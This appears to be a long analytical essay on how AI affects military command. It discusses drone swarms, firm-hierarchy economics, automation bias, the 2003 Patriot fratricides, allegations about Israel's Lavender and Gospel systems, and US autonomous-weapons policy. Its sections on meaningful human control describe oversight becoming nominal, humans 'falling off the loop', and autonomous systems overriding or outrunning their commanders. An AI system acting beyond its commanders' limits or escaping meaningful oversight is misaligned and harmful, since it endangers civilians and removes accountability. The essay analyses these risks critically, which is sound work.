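A general who gives a swarm a broad goal leaves much of the detail to the swarm. To control the detail, the general has to write more instructions, which takes up the attention the swarm was supposed to save.

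### What happened in firms

Companies adopted computer networks before armies adopted AI, and economists have studied what happened to company hierarchies. Much of this work builds on *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000). In Garicano's theory, a hierarchy reduces how much people need to learn, because workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists above them.

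So a firm has to choose, for each kind of problem, whether workers should learn to solve it or ask someone else. Suppose a lieutenant meets a problem ten times a year. Learning to solve it would take her three hours, and each call to the colonel takes half an hour. If everyone's time is equally valuable, she should learn it, because ten calls would take five hours. If a better radio link cuts each call to six minutes, ten calls take only one hour, so she should ask, and the colonel makes the decision. If new software then cuts the learning time to half an hour, she should learn it and decide for herself.

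Technology that makes communication cheaper therefore moves decisions up, and technology that makes knowledge cheaper moves them down. The effect on span of control is less simple. Suppose each subordinate meets one problem an hour and solves a share F of them alone, and the superior needs h hours to answer each question about the others. The superior's span is then

span = 1 / (h × (1 − F)).

If subordinates solve 60 percent of their problems and each answer takes six minutes (a tenth of an hour), one superior can handle 25 people. Software that raises the share to 80 percent doubles this span of control to 50. A faster link that halves the time per answer would also double it, if people kept asking as often. But because asking now takes less time, the organisation may train subordinates less. If the share they solve alone then drops to 20 percent, the span returns to 25, so the span alone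 would not show that subordinates had lost most of their independence.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested this theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's permission, who really decided on hiring, new products and sales, and how much workers controlled the pace and division of their work. The researchers then matched the answers to records of each firm's software from 2000 to 2006.

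Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines data on a company's orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one system. They had less autonomy in firms with intranets. Both differences were modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. In firms that used software for designing products and running machines, workers tended to have more autonomy and managers tended to supervise more people directly. Workers also seemed to have less autonomy in firms with intranets, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

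The ERP result is the most interesting for armies, because ERP merges data from many sources much as Maven does. In these firms ERP was associated with more delegation, whereas Simonetti and Tripodi fear that a shared picture will encourage micromanagement. Perhaps head offices delegated more because they worried less about plant managers who had the right figures.

Firms that trust their managers might simply be more likely to buy ERP. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used each continental European firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP began, because nearby firms tended to adopt ERP more. Distance from Walldorf shouldn't otherwise affect how much a head office delegates. The results again pointed to decentralisation, but one estimate was about nine times as large as the one from the simple comparison, and its standard error was more than half the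 size of the estimate itself. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that early tests have supported many of the theory's main implications. Garicano invented the theory, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the data show both centralisation and decentralisation, which would be hard to explain with the usual view that computers do only one or the other.

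Firms resemble armies in that both have senior people with little time and junior people with local knowledge. Three differences matter here.

The firms' software mostly gave people information, whereas an orchestrator does part of their job. Bloom and colleagues separately consider what happens when a machine takes over a worker's routine tasks. If the manager's tasks stay the same, the worker's share of the decisions falls. They found the opposite pattern in their firms, but those firms weren't replacing plant managers with software. The study is therefore a fair guide to what might happen when a lieutenant gets a better map, but a poor guide to what happens when a program takes over her drones.

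The simplified version of the theory that Bloom and colleagues use also assumes that a problem waits until somebody solves it, but in battle the truck can drive away first. Chen and Suen (2015), in *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages*, extend the theory to urgent problems. They find that urgency leads to fewer layers and wider spans, as the centralisation argument predicts, but also that employees at each level solve harder problems and that learning shifts disproportionately towards the bottom. Simonetti and Tripodi expect a "flash war", fought at machine speed, to favour centralised decisions at the higher levels. But if armies behave like Chen and Suen's firms, urgency would reduce the middle layers and leave the people at the bottom with more to decide.

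Finally, armies face enemies who try to cut their communications and kill their commanders, while factories usually don't. War also presents fewer of the recurring problems that make it worthwhile to train people in advance. Both differences make it riskier to apply numbers from factories to armies. The distinction between making communication easier and making knowledge easier to acquire should carry over better, because it depends only on people having limited time to learn and to ask for help.

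### Regimes that distrust their officers

In Garicano's theory, everyone in the organisation wants the same thing. Bloom and colleagues also describe a rival theory, dating back to Jensen and Meckling (1992), in which subordinates know more than the boss but want something different. The boss delegates if his ignorance would do more harm than their different aims.

Suppose that out of 100 decisions, headquarters would get 20 wrong because it doesn't know local conditions, while its officers would make ten that the leadership wouldn't want. The leadership should therefore delegate. If live feeds reduce headquarters' mistakes to five, the leadership should take the decisions back. This is a separate reason to expect centralisation, and it applies even to an army with ordinary officers.

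Some regimes, perhaps because they fear a coup, expect their officers to go against their wishes in 30 of the 100 decisions. Such a regime would have kept the decisions at headquarters even before the feeds arrived, and accepted the 20 mistakes. With the feeds, it makes five. It therefore has more reason to centralise, but it may already have centralised most decisions. AI might mainly reduce the mistakes this regime makes at headquarters, while the armies that actually move decisions there are those that used to trust their officers.

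Until now, a distrustful regime has needed officers to carry out its decisions, whoever made them, and officers can stall. A ruler who believed that machines would obey might value them for that reason alone.

Evidence about China, the case people most often have in mind, doesn't fit this argument neatly. Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, who predicts that combat will become too fast for the human brain and that people will have to give up most of their decision-making power "to highly intelligent machines". His prediction applies to generals as well as lieutenants. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* says that recent Chinese military thinkers have argued for more flexibility and local initiative, with help from new technology. Simonetti and Tripodi report that China wants AI to build a common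 picture of the battlefield and speed up decisions, which could serve either centralised or decentralised command.

One quotation and two brief summaries by Western writers don't establish what the Chinese leadership wants or what its army does. Officers who write about local initiative may be describing a weakness they hope to fix. But none of the three shows Chinese writers planning to use AI to centralise control under senior officers.

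*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI will help authoritarian governments with repression at home, because surveillance and censorship provide plenty of data and the regime agrees on what it wants. But a regime could be very good at watching its citizens with AI and still have to decide how much to trust a brigade commander who has lost radio contact.

### Which kinds of centralisation follow

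The argument's best-supported claim is that headquarters can see more of what happens at the front, as the Marines' advance in 2003 showed before modern AI existed. But this claim is one of the argument's premises, so it isn't a new finding.

Tasking also tends to pass through fewer people, at least where similar vehicles do routine work that the software can handle. The wider span of control is enough to explain this, but it doesn't make those people more senior.

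The four steps imply technical dependence without stating it. If one program coordinates 1,024 vehicles, all 1,024 depend on that program and on whoever maintains it. Much of this dependence may be on a contractor outside the chain of command.

The argument establishes only that senior leaders could take more decision rights, and that some would have reasons to. Whether they do depends on how much they trust their subordinates, how well communications hold up, and whether the software gives better information to headquarters or to lieutenants. A direct test would compare who had to approve the same kind of action before and after a force adopted the software. For example, if a lieutenant could redirect a search on her own authority before adoption but needed a colonel's approval afterwards, that decision right would have moved up. Simonetti and Tripodi's Afghan example gives the approval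 level but no earlier level to compare it with.

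## The argument that AI takes decisions away from commanders

In 2015, Kenneth Payne wrote that better communications had given senior officers more chances to interfere, and that he expected machines on the battlefield to move decisions back to the local level. Junior officers would not regain those decisions, however, because the local decision-maker "will not be human". Comparing who had to approve an action before and after a force adopted the software would therefore miss the actions that nobody approves.

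### Too fast to steer

Payne gives three reasons for a machine not to consult headquarters. Messages become distorted, waiting for an answer slows the action, and an enemy can attack the communications link. A machine that decides on the spot avoids these problems, so an army that makes its machines consult headquarters first loses much of the benefit of having them.

How much speed matters depends on how soon a decision is needed. Suppose two of the sergeant's search drones are flying towards each other at 20 metres a second each, and detect this when they are 400 metres apart. They will collide in ten seconds unless one changes course. If messages to her and back take two seconds and she needs 15 seconds to understand the problem, her answer will arrive too late. But if a drone sends a request to search a gully again, a 17-second delay won't prevent the search.

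If those two drones had been crewed aircraft, their pilots would have decided how to steer them, not a general. Speed therefore first takes decisions from people at the bottom of the hierarchy. Commanders lose decisions only if larger choices, such as which valley to search, also become urgent. Payne thinks an enemy can make them urgent. Where there is time, he accepts that a person should intervene, because it is "better to be right and lose a robot" than to kill the wrong people. But he calls pausing for guidance a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond by themselves.

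In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) thinks armies overvalue speed. He draws on John Boyd, whose decision cycle people often cite as a reason to act faster. Boyd thought the lower levels of an organisation work at a faster rhythm than the higher ones, and that the faster rhythm has to fit within the slower one. For example, drones can swerve in milliseconds while a brigade commander spends an hour choosing between valleys.

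That seems right for most of a campaign, but it doesn't protect the slower decisions completely. If a machine fires on a border post in half a second, it may commit a government that would have taken a week to decide. Johnson himself argues that tactical decisions have strategic effects, so limiting automation to the tactical level won't contain its consequences.

### Orders that nobody can finish writing

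Payne's other difficulty doesn't depend on the machines' speed. A commander has to specify what a machine should achieve, how hard it should fight, and what losses and violence are acceptable, but she often discovers her own answers only as events unfold. In the morning, the sergeant might be willing to lose five drones to find the helicopter crew, but at four o'clock, with a storm coming and a warm shape on a ledge in the western valley, she might risk all 40.

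People who work under vague orders have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal Survival, Payne (2018) treats it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but may not do what the other wants. He points out that people often fudge conflicting principles in the moment and decide afterwards what the right norm was. A machine needs its rules beforehand, and he argues that no set of rules can cover every contingency.

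This is harder with many drones. If the sergeant's instructions cover 99 percent of the situations a drone meets, and each of her 40 drones meets ten situations in an afternoon, she should expect about four that her instructions don't cover.

Payne also wrote that AI systems don't readily understand "good enough". That needs qualifying now that language models accept instructions such as "search until you're fairly sure". But the software still has to turn the phrase into a number of passes over the ground, and the sergeant may not know that number.

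Jensen and Kwon (2025) are more hopeful in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*. They suggest that a soldier could give a swarm an objective, its purpose, and her limits and preferences, as long as she and the algorithm share enough reference points. The army would collect these reference points as data from exercises and past decisions. The software could also estimate whether the mission was feasible.

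Suppose the software told the sergeant that she had a 30 percent chance of searching all four valleys before dark, but an 80 percent chance of searching three. She would have to decide before launch how much the fourth valley mattered. This would bring out some of her preferences early, which partly answers Payne. It wouldn't help with a choice that the software didn't predict. Jensen and Kwon also only propose the idea and don't report a test of it.

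### Software as a commander's staff

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) argues that AI can strengthen mission command. Matei and Reed think it works best when detailed reports go up the chain of command and short guidance comes down. They cite research in which more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse.

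In one scheme, software first organises raw data into linked records, a step called condensation. It then picks out what each commander needs, a step called distillation. A battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets one message saying that his main supply route is compromised and recommending another within four hours.

The article's evidence is thin. It opens with a Ukrainian captain who needs only one alert to request a strike, but a note says the scene is fictional. Much of the rest describes what existing programmes can do. The article also cites a simulation by West Point students in which decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11 minutes to 7.7. That result can't show whether junior officers had more freedom to decide.

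The scheme could even reduce that freedom. In one version, the commander and staff define three to five critical questions, and the software sends alerts about them. A fact nobody asked about may never reach the captain. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system that chooses what people see without disclosing what it left out has power over their "cognitive intake". Under mission command, a captain should also notice when his orders no longer make sense, which is harder if he sees only one alert while headquarters sees the whole battlefield. Information would be more centralised even if the captain kept all his decision rights.

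Matei and Reed acknowledge that senior leaders may be tempted to micromanage every tactical decision, and that people who overtrust AI may let it command them in practice. They mostly answer that armies should integrate the tools carefully. They also want to measure trust by tracking how often users adopt the software's recommendations. But a captain might accept 98 percent of them either because the software is excellent or because he has stopped checking.

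### Chen Hanghui's "singularity"

Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college went further than Payne, predicting that people would have to give up most of their decision-making power. He called the point at which combat outpaces the human brain a "singularity" in an article that Elsa Kania's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) dates to March 2016. Payne's argument concerns tactical machines, but Chen's passage is not limited to them. Scharre quotes the passage and fears that leaders could choose to start a war and then be unable to control its escalation or end it when they wished, though he considers this unlikely in the near or even medium term.

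"Most" could refer to the number of decisions or to their importance. If a swarm makes 10,000 course corrections while the sergeant makes five choices, the machines have made 99.95 percent of the decisions, but her five may include whether to search at all.

Chen's forecast has an American counterpart in Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023). It describes operators moving from "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to "on the loop", where the AI has more responsibility. Zweibelson thinks some operators are already "falling off" the loop because they can't keep up.

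*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) gives a more cautious account of Chinese thinking. According to Kania, some Chinese military thinkers expect commanders to keep final authority without taking part in each combat decision. She thought the Chinese armed forces were unlikely to have reached a consensus on removing people from the loop.

Kania also describes "skip-echelon command", a habit among Chinese commanders of bypassing the levels below them to direct units, or even individual weapons systems. Information technology has made this worse, which supports the view that better communications can move control upwards. AI might appeal to leaders who distrust their subordinates, but Kania points out that they might be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine.

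In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), international relations scholars in Beijing, instead expect AI to encourage decentralised networks whose structure keeps changing, at both the tactical and campaign levels. They think these networks will be more flexible and harder to destroy.

NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that Chinese military researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as important but distant. They worry about political risk, bias, reliability, and a lack of trustworthy data and skilled people.

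### If the link fails halfway through

These views differ most when something goes wrong, and the sergeant's search offers three ways to compare them. The examples are imaginary, so they can show how each argument works but not how often such problems would occur.

Payne's conclusion applies if jamming cuts the sergeant off from her drones, because they then choose their own routes under the rules they had at launch. If jamming only cuts her off from the brigade, she continues the search and no decision passes to a machine.

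If four lieutenants had each controlled ten drones from a nearby valley, the jamming would have had to break four short links to isolate all 40. With one sergeant in charge, it may need to break only one. One side predicts that tasking will be centralised in one person, and the other predicts that humans will lose control. In this case, centralisation makes the loss of control more likely, because a single failure could leave every drone to its software.

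Matei and Reed's scheme helps while the link is weak, since a line of text may get through when video doesn't. Once the link fails, the scheme can help only people who have the software and useful data with them. Johnson warns that junior officers may also be out of practice if their superiors have been making their decisions. Chen's point about pace hardly matters here, because the drones would be on their own however slow the search was.

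### If the order no longer serves its purpose

Suppose the missing crew reach a farmhouse and phone for help. The brigade sends a rescue helicopter up the northern valley, where ten drones are still searching. The sergeant recalls them if the link works. Otherwise, they keep looking for people who have already been found and get in the helicopter's way. A lieutenant in the valley would see the helicopter and clear the airspace without asking, because she knows what the search was for.

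Johnson warns that the goals an algorithm optimises may no longer fit a situation that has changed. This is closer to the problem Payne raises about intent than to his point about speed. Nobody has reconsidered the decision to continue since the sergeant gave her order, so it is misleading to say that the decision has passed to the drones.

Designers could allow the drones to abandon an order that no longer fits its purpose. That would transfer a real decision to the machines, but drones with that freedom might also prioritize finding the crew over staying on their side of the border. The sergeant wants them to use initiative about the helicopter but not about the border. She can rely on shared training and experience to make that difference clear to a lieutenant. Jensen and Kwon's reference points would have to make it clear to a machine.

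### If a general redirects one drone

In the last case, the links work and the order still makes sense, but the brigade commander notices a bright shape on a video feed and sends one drone to hover over it. Ten drones have been searching 60 areas in the northern valley, at ten minutes an area, and would have finished in an hour. The other nine need 70 minutes, which may be too long if it is about to get dark. If the diverted drone was also relaying messages for three others behind a ridge, those three lose contact. The commander may not see any of this on his screen.

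The swarm can also cancel out his instruction. If he sends a drone to check a ledge again, the software may mark the ledge as covered and turn back a drone that was already on its way there. He ends up with one drone over the ledge, the same as if he had left the swarm alone. Johnson quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in a complex system, other parts may block a change to one part, or cancel it out by becoming more active.

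Payne's argument doesn't explain this failure, because the machines weren't too fast and the commander could reach them. The case also counts against the idea that access gives a senior officer control, since the commander couldn't foresee what his instruction would do. Johnson calls senior commanders who intervene from afar "tactical generals" and expects them to add to the confusion.

A lieutenant might have told the commander that the drone was a relay. Designers could make the software show him the ten-minute delay and the three lost connections before he confirmed the instruction. This would be a good use of Matei and Reed's condensed reports and would probably help him more than another video feed.

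### Goals from the top and execution by machines

In 2020, after the head of Britain's armed forces speculated about an army with 30,000 robots, Payne described an arrangement that would partly reconcile the two sides. Leaders far from the fighting would set the goals and rules of engagement in advance, which he calls having a human "before the loop".

Machines would then command the tactical action. Payne borrows from "mosaic warfare", a DARPA concept in which a tactical leader draws on a reserve to assemble whatever mix of forces suits the moment. In his version, the leader is a machine, and it draws on the reserve without asking people because asking would take too long.

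Brigade and division commanders, in between, would be the "squeezed middle". They would increasingly look after the reserve that the machines draw from. Payne sums up their future as "Less 'rise of the machines', more 'rise of the loggie'" (a "loggie" is a logistics officer). He calls this vision speculative and far off. He expects robots to join human platoons first. He thinks commanders in the middle will keep their creative role for now, perhaps with AI to help them rehearse their options.

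This division of work is close to what Scharre expects for swarms. It would work well when the link was lost, because the machines wouldn't need one, but badly when an order no longer made sense, because the people who understood the order's purpose would be far away.

It also seems unlikely that mid-level commanders would be left with only upkeep and supervision. If the reserve holds 100 vehicles and two machine commanders each request 60, someone or something has to decide how to divide them. A rule could give each 50, but the right division depends on which fight matters more at the time. If senior leaders decide, the machines have to wait for them. If software decides, it is setting priorities between battles, which is a larger role than tactical command. Otherwise, the brigade commander still has an important decision to make.

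### When the top cannot predict the machines

Under Payne's arrangement, fewer, more senior people would make the decisions left to humans. But people at every level, including the top, would have less control over how those decisions were carried out.

This arrangement can be just as centralised when the machines are unpredictable. Generals have never been able to predict exactly how a captain would take a hill, and armies that practise mission command consider the captain's freedom to choose a strength. But a general could usually expect a well-trained captain not to shell the village beside the hill. So it matters which parts of a machine's behaviour senior commanders can predict.

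A sergeant commanding a drone swarm doesn't need to know which drone will find the crew they are searching for. She can be fairly confident that none will cross a border if separate software reliably enforces that limit. But if she can't tell whether the drones will abandon a valley when a storm arrives, she has lost control of a choice she cares about, even if she is still formally in command.

Payne warns that military AI systems may make "radical, unexpected and altogether inhuman moves", as game-playing systems do. In a game, though, a strange move still follows the rules and aims at winning. A general could accept similar surprises from a swarm if she had stated the goal and the limits well. Such surprises become dangerous when she has left out something she cares about, because the swarm may find a method that nobody thought to forbid.

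One test of control would be to change an instruction and see whether the drones' behaviour changes as intended. If the sergeant tells them to stay 500 metres further from the border and they do, she controls that limit. If she asks them to search more thoroughly and can't tell what they will do differently, she has much less control over how they trade speed against care. A government could run the same test on a larger force, at least in exercises.

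Somebody also has to translate a political aim into terms that a machine can use. "Avoid provoking the neighbours" might become a distance from the border, a threshold for opening fire, and a weight for how much delay matters. A minister is unlikely to choose those numbers herself. The staff officers and engineers who choose them may be few and quite junior, but they could have more influence over the machines than the colonels they replaced.

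## Whether the human still decides

Targeting software usually sends its proposals to a person for approval, and officials point to that person when critics ask who decides. But a person can approve a proposal without deciding anything, much as people accept a phone app's terms without reading them.

### What a decision requires

Suppose software labels a truck as a rocket launcher and prompts a major to approve a strike on it. Her approval is a real decision only if she has information besides the software's label, enough time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the power to refuse.

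A reviewer who sees only a photograph with a yellow box around a truck can check that the box contains a truck, but she can't easily tell whether the cylinders on its back hold rockets or milk. Suppose the software mislabels 10 of every 100 targets. A reviewer with a separate source, such as a patrol's report, might catch eight of those errors, while a reviewer with only the photograph might catch two. In both cases, headquarters can claim that a human reviewed every target, but the reviewer with only the photograph misses four times as many errors.

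Software can also influence the decision before it proposes anything, because the label "hostile" that it gives a contact looks like a fact by the time it reaches the major. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) points out that software which only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead someone further down the chain to use force.

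The average time per decision matters less than whether the operator can spend an hour on one odd case. If a new proposal arrives every minute, spending an hour on one truck leaves 60 others waiting. The operator also has to know both what a launcher looks like and how the software fails. An expert on launchers may not know that the software confuses them with milk tankers in fog.

An officer's right to refuse may mean little if refusing is risky for her. If she rejects a real launcher and it fires that night, the records will show that she overruled a correct warning. But if she approves a strike on what turns out to be a milk tanker, she can say she followed the procedure. This gives even a conscientious officer a reason to approve when in doubt.

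During exercises, an army could plant known mistakes among the proposals and count how many the reviewers reject. It could learn more about these conditions this way than by tracking approval rates.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 paper by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After a first answer, they could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer. The researchers also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience using it.

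People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little experience were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they switched.

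The experiment doesn't establish that an army's short introductory course would make sceptics trust AI without teaching them when to doubt it, and so be worse than no course. Horowitz and Kahn didn't randomly assign experience with AI, so the people who had more of it may have differed in other ways.

Members of the public also make poor stand-ins for officers. They weren't trained to recognise aircraft, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Officers should know the task better, but they work under deadlines and often learn to trust their equipment. These differences could make officers more or less biased than the public.

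In another 2024 study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants tried to tell enemies from civilians in images that were hard to read, and a robot disagreed with them at random. They reversed their decision in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell. Some deference was understandable because they didn't know that the advice was random, but many changed a decision about whether to kill because a robot they had just encountered disagreed.

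Professional training doesn't reliably prevent people from acting on false automated warnings. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. The other instruments showed a healthy engine, but the pilots shut it down. Many later remembered supporting signs of a fire that the simulator had never displayed. So asking a reviewer afterwards whether she checked the evidence may not reveal whether she did.

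Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about which AI-enabled systems they would trust. These officers are closer to the people who would make these decisions, but an officer who says he distrusts a system may still accept its answer when he is tired. A better test would give officers their usual task under realistic time pressure and include some advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

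### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The computer of a US Army Patriot air-defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Tornado's two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

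The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules for self-defence. The computer's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and not taught them enough about spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment had probably prevented a reply.

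The crew could have held fire, but their only information was the computer's classification and an unanswered query. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification, though a broken friendly transmitter would also have failed to reply.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. American investigators found that the system had mistaken his aircraft for a missile. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew had decided only to ready their launchers, not to fire. But they had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

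In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. With so few real targets, even a small rate of misclassification was dangerous. The board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

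The board also considered Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. A crew that took five minutes to confirm each track would have protected the Tornado but might not have stopped a missile. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be the more serious mistake, but the army used the same settings where many friendly aircraft were flying. Somebody could have reconsidered those settings before the war, when there was far more time to decide than the crew had.

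### Gospel and Lavender

The dispute over Israel's targeting software in Gaza is about human reviews of targets that reportedly took less time than the Patriot crew had. Most of the detailed allegations come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. He reported in November 2023 on Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and in April 2024 on Lavender, which concerns people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that a targeting system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year before that.

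Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to Abraham. They said it used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the threshold for marking people, and at one point early in the war the system had marked up to 37,000. Other software, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and an officer then approved the strike.

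These sources said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender about 90 percent accurate, and then let officers adopt its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources also said the army at times accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians when targeting a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

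These accounts conflict about what Lavender was, but only partly about the reviews, since a directive can require independent examination while officers in a busy unit spend 20 seconds on it. Public evidence doesn't establish how common such short reviews were, how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or what counted as an error in the accuracy check, and outsiders can't settle these questions unless the army releases its records. A 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong entries on the list, which is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

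If the allegation of 20-second reviews is true, a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain them. One officer would need about 206 hours to spend 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names. Thirty officers working 206 hours each could spend ten minutes on each name. So the army could probably have given each name a much longer review, although ten minutes would help only if the officers had other evidence to look at.

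AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that rising civilian deaths in Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon fuelled fears that military AI tools had contributed. They may have, but the alleged tolerance for 15 or 20 civilian deaths would have been a human decision. Even with a perfect classifier, strikes under that rule would still kill many civilians. Carefully reviewing each name wouldn't change the rule either, unless the reviewer had the power to reject the rule itself.

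### Meaningful human control

These approvals may have lacked what activists, diplomats and engineers call "meaningful human control", which means that people keep enough understanding, time and power to be accountable for a use of force. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control.

Van Diggelen's group at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, proposes a division of labour in which people make every moral decision and machines may only carry those decisions out. A torpedo that homes in on a ship carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes at a certain sound leaves more to the machine, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves more still. The group admits that nobody can draw a clear line across this range, and leaves it to experts to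 judge how much freedom the machine has.

They also distinguish control before a moral problem arises from control during it. Early control leaves time to think, but the facts may change, while later control can use the latest facts but may leave only seconds to act. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and staying able to adjust them at the last minute. The Patriot crews had very little of either kind of control, because others had chosen the classification criteria and the crews had only a minute to question the result.

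Some dilemmas are hard to settle in advance. Van Diggelen's group retells an American colonel's example of Taliban fighters shooting from the roof of an apartment building that may contain families. The soldiers could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Anyone writing a rule beforehand would have had to weigh the risk to the soldiers against the risk to families who might not be inside.

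Putting a person in the process can also make things worse if she can't influence the decision. She then becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system, and her presence makes that system look safer than it is.

UN experts on autonomous weapons have recently moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows for different arrangements in different circumstances. A ship under missile attack on the open sea may need faster automatic responses than a patrol in a town, and has fewer civilians nearby. But a government can call almost any arrangement appropriate to its context, so the new phrase needs minimum requirements, which could include the four conditions for the major's decision.

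### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They expect the human role to move from control towards command as robots become more capable, so they propose "meaningful human command", in which machines take the subordinate's place in mission command.

The proposal suits one person in charge of many machines better than constant supervision does, because nobody can properly approve every action of 40 drones. It also focuses attention on the orders, where a mistake affects every machine.

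The main objection is that the proposal accepts less control and makes the loss sound more respectable. Mission command works because a subordinate can understand the purpose, question an order and answer for his actions. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list several of its principles as only partly applicable to machines. In Australian doctrine, for example, trust is mutual and depends on competence at the assigned task. A commander can test a drone's competence, but the drone can't trust the commander.

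Commanders are already responsible for missiles, which can't share a commander's purpose, so this objection doesn't defeat the whole idea. But it does mean that command can't replace control. When an order no longer serves its purpose, as in the search that continued after the crew had been found, someone still has to notice and be able to recall the drones.

### The American rules in December 2026

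The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 text, like the original, doesn't define those levels.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. According to Lawfare, the revised directive still neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon, but determines which ones need an extra review.

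That review requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people. A Patriot battery seems close to this description. There are good reasons for such systems to be fast, but they also leave the supervisor the least time to correct them. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as the sergeant's search drones.

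The directive requires that operators have clear information about a weapon's status and procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that respects the chain of command. It also holds commanders at every level accountable for civil liberties. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a system could meet that definition without anyone approving individual strikes. The deadline passed in September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available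 guide.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine, which may indicate where policy is heading, envisages moving from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

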